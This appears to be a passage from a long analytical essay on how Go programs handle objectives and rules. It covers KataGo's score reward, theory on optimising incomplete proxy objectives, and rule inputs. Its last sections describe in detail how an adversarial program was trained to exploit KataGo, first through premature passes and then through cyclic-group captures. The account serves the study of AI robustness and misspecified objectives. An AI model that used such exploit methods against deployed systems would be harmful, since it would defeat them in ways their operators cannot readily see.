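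Some of what looks like the effect of a different objective is probably just weaker play. Some overreaching is expected, because a program that maximises the margin should take gambles that a win-only program declines, like the invasion in the first table. But those gambles should pay off on average, and Metta described the program's as self-delusional. The refusal to sacrifice could also come from either the objective or weak play. According to the paper's conclusion, the program couldn't give up points to improve its winning chances, which is correct play if the objective is points alone. But according to the account of the games, it wouldn't give up a few stones for a better final result, which is a mistake under either objective.

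The comparison with SAI isn't perfectly controlled either. The team trained Leela Zero Score for score but accepted a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the old one, so a network that scored better without winning more often would have been rejected. SAI's first run had no such test, and its network received two extra kinds of information about the board. These differences probably don't account for all 1,500 points, but the figure comes from one training run on a small board. The result is good evidence that this way of replacing wins with scores works badly, but weaker evidence that every such method must work badly.

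### KataGo's small reward for points

David Wu, who developed KataGo and posts as lightvector, left the win in charge and added a smaller reward for points. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets it out, the search maximises the sum of two terms. The first is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is

score term = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

where x is the final margin, b is the width of the board and c sets the weight. Wu began with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. Before each search, the program sets x₀ to the margin that its network currently expects.

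The arctangent is steepest at x₀ and flattens out on both sides, so a few points more than expected are worth having, but a very large gain is worth little more than a good one. Because x₀ changes during the game, a loss by 38 still counts as better than a loss by 42 when the program is 40 points behind. The second term always lies between −c and +c, so no number of points can make a certain loss better than a certain win.

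On a full-sized board with c at 0.4, one point near the expected margin is worth about 0.7 percentage points of winning chance. For the three moves in the first table, with x₀ at 12 and each expected margin treated as certain, the invasion's four extra points are worth about 2.6 percentage points, less than the six percentage points of winning chance it loses. The seven points that the over-cautious defence gives up are worth about 4.5 percentage points. KataGo's formula therefore ranks the ordinary defence highest, and most people would choose it too. When the score is uncertain, the averaged curve is flatter, so each point is worth less.

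*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes such an added score reward as an ad hoc, hand-tuned curve that works well in practice. According to the Jane Street post, KataGo became popular for handicap games because score is its secondary goal. Neither source measures the benefit. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation, so the score reward can't have done much harm. But Wu published no training run without it, so we don't know how much strength, if any, KataGo lost by using it.

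KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. When Wu removed those predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same level. He explains that the result alone doesn't show which part of the board lost the game, while a map of ownership does. Predicting the score helped KataGo learn to win, even though maximising the score had made Leela Zero Score worse at winning.

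Rewarding a means even slightly can lead an agent to neglect the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can either stay at an intermediate goal or go for a final goal, which brings a large reward but is followed by a long time elsewhere. If the proxy reward gives even slight credit for the intermediate goal, staying there can bring more reward on average, and the agent never moves on. KataGo doesn't have this problem because a game of Go ends and the program gets its score once, so it can't keep collecting points instead of winning.

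### A general model of incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when it does harm to optimise an objective that leaves out some of what people value. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so only some combinations are possible. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value.

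Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the process would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, so the total falls to about 14.

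The second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. The main one is compactness, which means roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level of utility chosen in advance. If that holds, and some attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Without compactness, this result does not hold for some proxy.

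The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak. It guarantees harm only if the missing attributes can fall far enough. In his example, happiness x and beauty y can't be negative, 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can't exceed 20, and utility is x + y. Maximising happiness alone leads to a utility of about 4.25. Compactness holds wherever someone starts, but this result is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each and a gain for someone who started with 2 of each.

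It is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Optimising a proxy can make things worse even if there is a limit to how bad they can get.

Neth suggests two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, at least one missing attribute is above its minimum in the best possible states. Optimising the proxy then never leads to the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Both conditions make it bad for the missing attributes to reach their minimum, but the claim that they do reach it still comes from the first theorem.

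### Where Go departs from the model

Suppose a player values both the chance of winning and the margin, but the reward depends only on the chance of winning. Neth's conditions are easy to meet. Minimal Balance holds because the best result is a certain win by a wide margin. Actual Balance also holds if the player leads by 12 points and would rather keep that lead with a 99% chance of winning than be certain of winning by half a point. The first theorem then predicts that a fully optimised program will win by the smallest possible margin.

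The programs don't do that. Leela Zero beat the weak network by about six points on average, and SAI without score-seeking won by seven or eight. The theorem's proof also fails in a won endgame. It requires every point the program gives up to increase its chance of winning, but once the win is safe, that chance can't increase. A perfect win-only player could therefore win by any margin, so it isn't enough to reply that the theorem describes the end of optimisation and these programs hadn't got there.

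Earlier in the game, a leading program that gives up three points to remove a small risk is making a real trade-off, as the model describes. SAI's results show both this trade-off and wasted points. Against the weak network, SAI recovered ten points without losing more games, so giving up those points had not made it safer. Larger gains did make it lose more games.

The unlimited harm described in the second theorem doesn't arise either, because a win can't be smaller than half a point. Compactness doesn't help decide the matter, because it concerns states below the lower limits, and a Go board has no such states.

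Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider something close to waste. In their worst case, a robot destroys an arbitrarily large amount of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. They call this result unsatisfying and then assume an efficient robot, which gives up a missing attribute only to gain more of what the proxy includes. They show that with such a robot, a well-chosen proxy improves matters at least for small changes, and a person can sustain the improvement by updating the proxy. A win-only Go program violates the efficiency assumption whenever it gives up a point and gains nothing in return.

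The difference affects the remedy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risks of a badly specified objective. That makes sense when harder optimisation takes more from whatever the objective omits. But less search would make a Go program play worse without making it keep its spare points.

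A program trained only to win is indifferent between two moves that are equally likely to win, even if one would win by more points. A tie-breaker favoring the larger margin would hardly ever apply, because the program's estimates are noisy and seldom exactly equal. For the program to choose larger margins consistently, its objective has to include the score, as KataGo's does, and it will then sometimes accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a few more points.

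## Giving the program the rules as an input

A program that values points still has to count them under some rule set. A single network that plays under several rule sets needs to receive the rules as input along with the board, and to train on games played under each set. Go programmers discussed how to do this in March 2017, after Deep Zen Go lost to Mi Yuting with a value network trained for the wrong komi.

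### Early designs

In the mailing-list thread Morawiecki started about that game, David Ongaro proposed giving the value network the komi as an extra input during training. He expected this to work better than training a separate network for each komi, because a small change in komi leaves the winner unchanged in many positions. Álvaro Begué instead suggested giving the network a separate output for each komi.

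Detlef Schmicker answered that the program Oakfoam already had a komi input. It consisted of six layers, three komi values for each colour, trained on games between strong amateurs. Komi of 5.5 and 6.5 shared a layer because they differ little under Chinese scoring. The winner changes only if Black leads by exactly 6 points before komi, and on a full board the area lead is always odd. Schmicker had not really tested whether the layers helped.

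Pascutto thought the choice of design mattered less than the shortage of games at different komi values. He added that with enough such games, a separate network for each komi would play better than a shared one.

*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes the version with several outputs, built by a team in Taiwan that did not include KataGo's David Wu. The network has 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5 in steps of one. The team generated 30 million self-play games and played each one until every point on the board had an owner, so a single game could supply all 41 labels. If Black finished 3 points ahead before komi, the game counted as a Black win at every komi below 3 and as a loss at every komi above it.

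This gets more labels out of each game, but Pascutto's doubt about re-scored games still applies. The policy that played those games had no komi input, so it could not play more safely or more boldly when the komi changed.

The extra outputs still helped. At 7.5 komi, the program with 41 outputs won 60.4% of 500 games against the same program with one output. When the team also trained the network to predict who would own each point, the figure rose to 67.6%. At 6.5 komi, they report only a slight improvement from using the right output. In their collection of human games with that komi, 0.78% ended with Black winning by half a point, the only result a komi of 7.5 would reverse. Kato's team was right that such games are rare, at least when both players use the same komi.

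Human games can be a misleading check, as a test at 0.5 komi shows. The network gave Black a 63% chance of winning at the start, which is sensible when White gets almost no compensation. But Black won only 39.88% of the collected games, because people use that komi when White is the stronger player. As a result, a network trained only for 7.5 komi happened to have the smaller error early in the game. After about 150 moves, the network given the correct komi was more accurate.

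### What KataGo varies

David Wu wrote, in a forum thread he started as lightvector in December 2017, that if he were trying to make a strong Go program, he would vary the komi at random in the training games and give it to the network as an input. KataGo's first published training run did this for several rules at once, as detailed in the latest version of Wu's paper, from November 2020.

| Setting | How the training games varied it |
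| --- | --- |
| Repeated positions | Two versions of the rule, equally often |
| Moves that remove the player's own stones | Legal in half the games |
| Komi | Normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, cut off three standard deviations from the mean and rounded to the nearest half point; a standard deviation of 10 in 5% of games |
| Board size | 19-by-19 in 37.5% of games, later 50%; otherwise 9-by-9 to 18-by-18, with larger boards more common |
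| Handicap | Up to three free moves for Black, in 5% of games |

By this scheme, roughly one game in six had a komi of 7.5, and about as many had 6.5.

Besides the board, KataGo's network receives ten numbers that describe the game as a whole. Five record whether each of the last five moves was a pass. The others encode the komi, the rule on repetition, whether players may remove their own stones, and whether the komi and board size together are odd or even. Wu divides the komi by 15, so 7.5 becomes 0.5 and 6.5 becomes about 0.43, with the sign depending on whose turn it is. The first layer turns the ten numbers into adjustments that it adds at every point of the board. Later layers produce both the proposed moves and the estimated chance of winning, so a different komi can change either.

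Self-play also removes the shortage of games that worried Pascutto. The program picks a komi at random, plays both sides with that komi in its input, and labels the game with the result. The moves therefore suit the komi that decides the winner, unlike the moves in relabelled games.

Wu included the variety mainly to make KataGo more useful to people analysing their own games. He thought it very likely had only a limited effect on strength and learning speed, but he published no comparison run without it.

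All of these games used area scoring, and the paper lists no input for the scoring method. A later run, from December 2019 to June 2020, added territory scoring. KataGo's published history lists support for Japanese rules among that run's main additions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) confirms that KataGo's training later included both scoring methods, although a modified form of Tromp-Taylor rules remained the most common rule set.

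Wu later also changed how the program chose the komi. In *AI Training*, a forum thread started by Elom0, he explained that KataGo now starts with the komi its network estimates to be fair and then varies it at random. A result is most informative when either side could have won, so this gives the network better evidence about what a point is worth. The range of board sizes had also widened to span 7-by-7 to 19-by-19.

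### Why Japanese rules were harder

The scoring code for self-play must produce a result without human help. Under Japanese rules, it would have to work out the hypothetical play that settles disputes about dead stones. Robert Jasiek, who has written extensively about Go rules, objected in the 2017 thread that this requires perfect play, which no program can compute for positions in general.

Wu listed his requirements in another thread, *KataGo planned rules*. The players should settle everything by taking turns, with no hypothetical moves and no going back to an earlier position. Every action had to be a pass or correspond to a point on the board, so that existing Go software could represent it. The rules also had to give a result when the players moved at random, as they do at the start of self-play. Within those limits, the rules should give the usual Japanese result when the players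 are competent.

His first idea, in 2017, was to start from Tromp-Taylor scoring and subtract a point from each player's score for every stone they place. The area lead and the territory lead differ only when one player has placed more stones than the other, so the deduction turns the area lead into the territory lead. After two passes in a row, the game would enter a cleanup phase in which players could capture dead stones without losing points for the stones they placed.

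Jasiek replied that this would lead to "pass-fights", in which players manoeuvre over who passes first, but said he was too busy to check examples. Another user, moha, asked whether a player could ever benefit from playing first in the second phase. A player can, which is why KataGo has two cleanup phases.

### Two cleanup phases

The cause is ko, a position in which the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. After one player captures, the other must play elsewhere before recapturing, and usually makes a threat that the opponent has to answer. Under Japanese rules, threats elsewhere on the board don't count when deciding whether a group is alive. So a group that was safe because of such threats may need a protective move once the players have to settle its status.

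KataGo's rules introduce the necessary changes one at a time.

1. The main game proceeds normally until both players pass.
2. In the first cleanup phase, only the rule on ko changes. A player who wants to recapture in a ko must first spend a turn lifting the ban on that particular recapture. A threat elsewhere no longer lifts it.
3. After two more passes, the second cleanup phase begins. The same ko rule applies, and each player also gets one point for every stone they place. After another two passes, the code counts the score.

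Suppose a dead white stone sits in the middle of Black's territory, with four empty points around it. If the players agree that it is dead, Black gets one point for the stone, one for the point under it and four for the empty points, making six. In the second cleanup phase, Black can capture it by placing four stones while White passes. Black then gets one point for the captured stone, one for the point it occupied and four in compensation, again making six. Without the compensation, Black would get only two.

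Suppose the new ko rule means White needs a move to protect a group. Under Japanese rules, White should make the move before the end and lose a point of territory. With a single cleanup phase, White could make it there and get the point back, as long as White had the first turn. The player who passed first gets that turn, so both players would use up ko threats trying not to pass second. With two phases, the ko rule changes before the compensation begins, so White has to protect the group in the main game or the first cleanup phase and loses a point either way.

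Apart from some special cases, the final count is equivalent to Wu's first idea, with players losing a point for each stone they play in the main game and the first cleanup phase. The scoring code can then add up ownership point by point, much as it does under area scoring.

### Where the rules still differ

Wu doesn't claim an exact match. One example on KataGo's current rules page is a corner shape called "three points without capturing". Under KataGo's rules, it usually gives Black three points, as traditional Japanese practice did. The modern Japanese rules treat it as a standoff worth no points unless Black plays it out, which leaves Black with two. A few other exotic shapes also differ. According to the page for KataGo's opening books, players may also pass with neutral points unfilled, which almost never affects the strategic outcome.

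Some mismatches were found only when other people looked for them. In the first draft of KataGo's rules, the ban on recapturing applied to an empty point. A forum user called Matti found positions with several linked kos where this gave the wrong result, so Wu attached the ban to a stone instead. He knew that longer chains of kos could still produce a one-point error, but accepted it to avoid complicating the program. In *KataGo planned rules*, he also doubted that the network would see such positions often enough in training to learn even the wrong answer.

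A more ordinary position, "double ko death", caused trouble later. In this position, a group involved in two kos should count as dead. The next version of the rules listed double ko death among the cases it handled correctly, but around the start of 2021 Wu found that the rules did not give the Japanese result in basic examples and issued a correction. By then KataGo had completed a five-month training run.

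The rules Wu wrote were a proxy for the intended objective, Japanese scoring. Self-play couldn't have revealed the difference, because the code that determined the winner contained the mistake.

### Which changes need new training

The 2021 correction changed the scoring code but not the networks already trained with the old code. Wu warns that a network trained under the old rules may still misjudge these positions in the new software, so users need to update both the network and the software. The old network has an input for the rules, but its weights still connect the Japanese setting with results from the old scoring code.

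Wu expects a different outcome for a repetition called "sending two, returning one", in which a player gives up two stones and then recaptures one. This can restore an earlier position, and under area scoring neither player loses points by it. Many Chinese tournaments forbid it, whereas KataGo's rules for simple ko end the phase when a player passes twice in the same position. Wu thinks that a network trained with KataGo's rule should work unmodified in a program that enforces the ban. He says much the same about computer tournaments that declare long cycles a win, loss or draw.

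How much code changes is therefore a poor guide to whether a network needs retraining. Forbidding a pointless cycle leaves the best result the same in nearly every position, but changing a group from alive to dead can change the winner. This may happen long before search can reach the cleanup phases and correct the network's estimate.

| Rule change | New training? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Komi from 7.5 to 6.5 | No | The input and the training games cover both |
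| Area to territory scoring, KataGo's 2019 paper | Yes | No territory games and no input for the scoring method |
| Area to territory scoring, KataGo since the 2020 run | No | The training games include both |
| The 2021 correction | Yes | The network learned from the old results |
| Ban on sending two, returning one | Probably not | The repetition gains nothing under either version |

Wu's two remarks are an expert's expectations. He reports no experiment that compares old and new networks on double-ko positions, or that introduces the ban and measures its effect. New training may not correct the network's play, because the relevant positions have to occur often enough for the network to learn them.

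### Inside the sampled range

When a program trains on a mixture of rule sets, the quantity that training reduces is an average:

overall error = sum over rule sets of (share of training positions × average error under that rule set)

The average error can be low even if the error is high under a rule set that training rarely samples, or in a kind of position that seldom occurs. Ignoring handicaps and the occasional extreme komi, the settings in Wu's paper include two repetition rules, two rules on removing one's own stones, 13 komi values and 11 board sizes, which make 572 combinations. Under the paper's sampling scheme, only about two dozen of the 4.2 million games would be 9-by-9 games with a komi of 4 and particular settings for the other two rules. If KataGo plays well under that combination, it must mostly be using what it learned under similar ones.

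This is probably reasonable for komi, where the best play is nearly the same at neighbouring values. It is less safe for a rule that matters only in rare shapes, because most training games would have gone the same way without it.

Wu's published strength tests don't establish how much KataGo's strength varies across rule sets. His comparison with other programs used about 21,000 games, all under Tromp-Taylor rules with 7.5 komi. During training, a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. Some rules varied between these games, but the komi stayed at 7.5. The test counted all the games together, so a network could pass while getting weaker under one rule set.

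The run that added Japanese rules overtook the earlier 19-day run in 12 to 14 days and ended more than 700 rating points stronger. The wider range of rules didn't prevent progress, but Wu improved other parts of the training at the same time. The comparison also doesn't test Pascutto's claim that a separate network would do better. Testing that would require training one network on each rule set alone and playing each against the shared network under that rule set, with equal computation.

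KataGo's opening books for small boards offer some evidence that the program distinguishes between the rules. On a 7-by-7 board, the fair komi appears to be 9 under area scoring and 8 under Japanese scoring. KataGo's analysis also includes a new line for White that is clearly better under Japanese rules but only equal under area scoring. KataGo's notes attribute the difference to who plays last. This agrees with the scoring formula, in which Black's territory lead is one point smaller than the area lead when Black places the last stone. On 9-by-9, KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* finds the same four best first moves under both scoring methods.

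The 7-by-7 line is a distinguishing case, and KataGo evaluates it differently when the rules change. But games on such a small board are short, so search can often reach the end and get the exact score from the code. The result is therefore better evidence about the whole program than about its network, and it doesn't show that KataGo is equally reliable in the middle of a full-sized game.

### Outside the sampled range

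An input can have settings that the training games never used. Wu's paper lists three rules on repetition as possible inputs. Under simple ko, a player may not immediately restore the position before the opponent's last move. The two stricter rules forbid returning to any earlier position, and differ in whether it matters whose turn it is. The training games in the paper used only the two stricter rules. A user could still select simple ko, but the network had not learned what that setting meant. Similarly, the network accepts any number for komi, but its estimate for a komi of 100 would be an extrapolation.

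Varying the rules doesn't ensure variety in the positions either. *Updates and a New Run*, a Jane Street post about KataGo, describes unusual shapes as a blind spot of modern Go programs. To study one famous problem full of such shapes, Wu started self-play games from positions in the problem, without telling the program which moves people thought best. He set the komi to the network's estimate of a fair value, with some random variation, because the aim was to find the best score, not just a win. KataGo had already trained under the rules of Go, but it still needed games from these positions.

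A rule that the network has no input for is harder still. Suppose a tournament counted each corner point twice. The network would receive the same numbers, so it would propose the same moves and estimate the same chances of winning. A programmer could add the new rule to the scoring code in a few minutes. But KataGo does not play rollouts, so the correct count would affect its choices only when search reached the end of the game.

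## KataGo's early passes and the dispute over which rules it follows

KataGo's network has received the scoring rule as an input since 2020, so in principle it can play by whichever rule the user sets. In 2022 a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave found positions where this seemed to fail. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how they trained a weak program to beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. People would have scored the final positions as easy wins for KataGo, but the computer rules in force made them losses. Go players and researchers disagreed about whether KataGo had made a mistake and which rules it had been following.

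### An opponent trained to beat one program

The team froze KataGo's network and trained a second program, the adversary, on games against it. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own turns, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights, and it could make only the moves allowed to an ordinary player. To give the untrained adversary a chance of winning, the team first matched it against a weaker KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, the team gave it a stronger opponent, ending with the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating.

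This took about 20 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of what KataGo's training had used. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. In that mode KataGo plays directly from its policy network, which the team estimated to be as strong as a weak professional. The adversary is otherwise a very poor player, and a team member who was a novice at Go beat it overwhelmingly.

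The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. A human opponent would call these stones dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

The games used Tromp-Taylor rules with a komi of 6.5, modified so that the code removes stones inside the opponent's pass-alive territory before counting. A group is pass-alive if the other side couldn't capture it even if its owner always passed. KataGo's large, loose areas don't meet this condition, so the adversary's stray stones there count as alive. The empty points around them reach both colours and count for neither player. The adversary's corner has no KataGo stones in it, so the adversary keeps every point there.

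Suppose each side has placed 80 stones and neither has captured any. The adversary has used 26 stones to wall off a corner with 87 empty points. Its other 54 stones are scattered among KataGo's across the rest of the board, where all 114 empty points reach both colours.

| Invented figures | KataGo | Adversary | Lead before komi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players agree to remove the dead stones | 248 | 113 | KataGo by 135 |
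| Computer rules after two passes | 80 | 167 | Adversary by 87 |

Both sides have the same number of stones on the board, so under the computer rules the adversary leads by the number of empty points in its corner, without needing to save any of its stray stones.

These margins are close to those in the real games. In a sample of 250, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move (the pass, in the games it lost), its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

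To check that passing was the cause, the team changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games. KataGo could evidently win if it kept playing, so the value network's prediction of a huge win was reasonable in that case. Under area scoring, KataGo could capture the stray stones without losing points if the opponent passed in the meantime. But the prediction did not account for the opponent's ability to end the game immediately.

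### Why a little search removes the error

Without search, KataGo never checks what happens after it passes. Search lets it simulate the opponent passing in reply, which ends the game, and the scoring code then returns a definite loss.

One such visit sharply lowers the search's estimate for the pass. On the scale from −1 to +1, the value network rates the position after KataGo's pass at about +0.99. The first time the search tries the second pass, the result is −1, which brings the average down to about zero, or a 50% chance of winning. Another visit to the same reply lowers the chance to about 33%. A move that captures a stray stone still has an estimate near +0.99, so the search switches to that move.

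The search still has to try the opponent's pass, though, and it starts with the replies that the policy network rates as likely. If it has only a few visits, it may use them all on other replies. That probably explains why the adversary could still win when KataGo used eight visits per move, a setting at which the team estimated it was among the top 500 players in the world.

At eight visits, the adversary's win rate depended on how it predicted KataGo's moves. It won 15% of games when it used KataGo's policy network alone, which predicts the moves exactly only when KataGo doesn't search. It won 88% when it ran KataGo's own search at each of KataGo's turns, which takes more compute. So at eight visits KataGo would still pass wrongly in plenty of positions, but the adversary needed an accurate model of KataGo to find them. At 16 visits the adversary won only 8% of games even when it ran KataGo's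 search, and from 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, the programmer Bram Cohen suggests fixing this by checking, after every candidate pass, who would win if the opponent passed in reply. The check needs only one run of the scoring code. It also looks better than the team's restriction on passing, which can turn a win into a loss. In a standoff where neither side should move first, the restricted KataGo couldn't pass, so it played into the standoff, lost its stones and lost the game by 25.5 points. The unrestricted program passed and won by 8.5. Cohen's check would allow that pass, because KataGo wins there if both players pass.

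### Human convention

Some Go players thought KataGo had done nothing wrong. Even under Chinese rules, people normally remove dead stones by agreement, and an opponent who insisted on capturing every dead stone would be tiresome. KataGo is mainly a tool for people who want to play or analyse Go. On this view, Tromp-Taylor scoring is a proxy for the way people score, and KataGo did what its users wanted where the two differ, which would make its early passes a welcome case of goal misgeneralisation.

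The argument is right about the consequences for users. Cohen explains that on online Go sites a pass is an offer to agree on which stones are dead. If the players can't agree, they play on under Chinese scoring, and a pass no longer counts as such an offer. KataGo would lose nothing by passing early on such a site, because it could still capture the stray stones if the opponent disputed that they were dead.

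It is less convincing as an explanation of why KataGo passes. Self-play rewarded KataGo for winning and, to a lesser extent, for points, but never for saving people time. KataGo has optional settings for human-style play, including one called friendlyPassOk that makes it more likely to pass, but the team had turned them off.

The novice tried to copy the adversary's strategy by hand and couldn't make it work against KataGo as set up for the main tests. It did work against a KataGo program on a public Go server, which was running with friendlyPassOk turned on, and the novice won by 18.5 points under Tromp-Taylor rules. If KataGo's network passed whenever a person would consider the game over, a rough copy of the strategy should have worked in both cases. The difference suggests that friendlyPassOk caused the early passes in ordinary won positions, and that without it the network passed early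 only in a more particular kind of position. This is weak evidence, since one person played the games and the server program used a slightly older network.

With more search, KataGo stops passing early, but this does not settle whether its policy network has learned the human convention. Search gets the result of two passes from the scoring code, which applies whatever rules the user has set, so KataGo's behaviour with search shows only which rules the code applies.

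### The rules KataGo trained under

Other critics objected that the team had beaten KataGo under rules it hadn't been trained on. They pointed out that KataGo's self-play rules don't require a player to capture dead stones inside pass-alive territory, while the original Tromp-Taylor rules do. The objection fails because the team's matches used the same modification as KataGo's training. The modification also doesn't apply to these positions, since the areas around the stray stones aren't pass-alive, so KataGo loses under both versions.

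The modified Tromp-Taylor rules made up only an estimated few percent of KataGo's training, though no other rule set was more common. The share rises to perhaps 10–20% with close variants included. These differ in details, such as how they handle repetition, that don't affect the positions in dispute.

Only a few percent of KataGo's training games used this exact rule set, but that small share can't explain the error by itself. KataGo had trained on about 57 million games, so even 2% would be more than a million. The adversary learned to create these positions and judge them accurately from about 92,000 games. KataGo's training also included other area-scoring rules, and none of them has a stage at which players agree on dead stones.

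The team is right that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use. The pass was therefore a mistake under those rules, regardless of how a human referee would have scored the game. This doesn't explain why KataGo made the mistake, because a network can train under a rule for millions of games without encountering positions where a particular part of that rule matters.

### A rare case for the policy network

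The best explanation for the results is that the network seldom saw such positions in training. Strong players don't normally reach a board where one has a corner and some scattered, hopeless stones while the other surrounds everything else. The team similarly conjectures that the value network's prediction was so wrong because games against the adversary look very different from self-play.

The way KataGo trains supports this. Its policy network learns to copy the moves that search selects, and the searches in its self-play games used between 100 and 1,500 visits, more than the 32 at which the pass attack stopped working. If these positions had come up regularly in area-scoring games, search would usually have rejected the pass, giving the network many corrections to learn from. The network still passed, which suggests that it had few such corrections.

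The team also found that the problem isn't too hard for a neural network to learn. Shortly before the end of the game, the adversary's value network predicted a 98.6% chance of winning, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games. That network was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40, but it had trained almost entirely on positions of this kind. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show what KataGo would have to give up to judge them correctly.

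The adversary first trained against a network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Without search, that network lost every game to a program that made random legal moves. The strongest network did much better against this kind of opponent, though it still lost 45% of its games as Black to a program that played at random near the edge. White's komi usually decided those losses. The improvement is consistent with training slowly correcting the error, but the later network was also twice as deep, so some of the improvement may come from its larger size.

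People who accept this explanation can still disagree about whether KataGo needs fixing. A policy network suggests moves for search to check, and few people use a strong Go program with fewer than 32 visits. Training the network to recognise these positions might use capacity that it needs for more common ones, or make it less likely to end games that are over. But the team's result is a warning to anyone who uses the network alone because it is fast and plays at a professional level. Its win rate against ordinary opponents does not reveal this weakness, and neither does its own confidence, which is highest just before it loses.

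### Habits from territory scoring

Another explanation, from Cohen, is that Go programs sometimes pass when they should play on because they think in terms of Japanese scoring, even though they trained only on Chinese scoring. He is describing Go programs in general, but the part about training is wrong for KataGo, because the network in these matches had trained on both scoring methods.

This correction helps his explanation. A program trained only on area scoring would have had no games under Japanese rules to learn Japanese habits from. KataGo trained on many such games, and passing early is often correct in them because the cleanup phases let a player capture dead stones later without losing points.

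| Position with stray dead stones in a large, loose area | Territory scoring in KataGo | Area scoring in KataGo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What two passes do | Start a cleanup phase | End the game |
| Cost of capturing first, if the opponent passes | One point per stone placed | Nothing |
| Better choice for the player who surrounds them | Pass | Capture the stones, then pass |

The same stones therefore call for opposite moves, and only the rule setting in KataGo's input distinguishes the two cases. If the network had seen few such positions under area scoring, it might have relied on what it had learned from more familiar endings under territory scoring. The two explanations are compatible, since the rarity of the positions would explain why training never corrected the error, and the territory games would explain why the error was a pass.

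KataGo could have learned the same habit from area scoring, though, without any games under Japanese rules. Its code automatically removes dead stones from pass-alive territory, so the network had learned from many ordinary endings that it could safely leave them there. It may have applied this to any territory that looked secure, including large areas that aren't pass-alive.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

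The team used the same rule setting in all its matches, so the results can't show how much the network's choice depends on the rule input. A researcher could test this directly by running KataGo's network twice on each position in which KataGo passed, once with the input set to area scoring and once to territory scoring, with no search and everything else unchanged. The researcher would record the probability that the policy network gives to passing and the value network's estimate after the pass.

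If the network were much less likely to pass under area scoring, the rule input would at least be changing its play in the right direction, even if it still passed too often. If the input made no difference, the researcher would need to repeat the test on ordinary endings, where only one or two dead stones remain in an area that isn't pass-alive. A network that played correctly there but not in the adversary's positions would have learned the rule without applying it to unusual boards. If it passed under both settings even in ordinary endings, it would have a more general tendency to ignore dead stones, as both Cohen's explanation and the human-convention one suggest.

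Neutral points could help show whether KataGo's early passing matches how people play under Chinese rules or comes from territory scoring. In a position with dead stones and a few unfilled neutral points, a person playing under Chinese rules would fill the neutral points before passing, whereas a player used to territory scoring could pass immediately. If KataGo's network, set to area scoring, filled the neutral points and then passed with the dead stones still on the board, it would be playing as people do under Chinese rules. If it left the neutral points open, its early passing would be more likely to come from territory scoring.

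Another good test of Cohen's explanation would use a network that had never trained on territory scoring. KataGo's first published run used only area scoring, and the project makes its old networks public. If a network from that run also passed too early, territory games couldn't be the whole cause. If it didn't, the result would favour Cohen's explanation but wouldn't be conclusive, because the early networks also differ from the later ones in size and other details of their training. A cleaner comparison would be to train two small networks the same way, except that only one played territory games.

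Further training would test the rare-case explanation. A researcher could train the network on a few thousand more self-play games that start from the adversary's positions under area scoring, then try it on new positions of the same type. If it soon learned to play on, lack of experience would be enough to explain its early passes. The researcher would also need to check that the network still passed at the right time under territory scoring, since it might just have learned to pass less often under every ruleset.

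### An attack that works under any rules

After restricting when KataGo could pass, the team trained a new adversary that lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. Because KataGo actually loses the stones, the attack doesn't depend on how the game is scored. More search helps KataGo but doesn't remove the weakness. The adversary won 18 of 25 games against KataGo with ten million visits per move. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it couldn't find a move that saved the game even with a billion. A Go expert on the team also used the attack to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server. Cohen thinks the weakness is very hard to patch, because current Go programs can't use the results of a local fight to correct their overall judgement of a position, as human players do.

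## How far skill carries over to games with other rules

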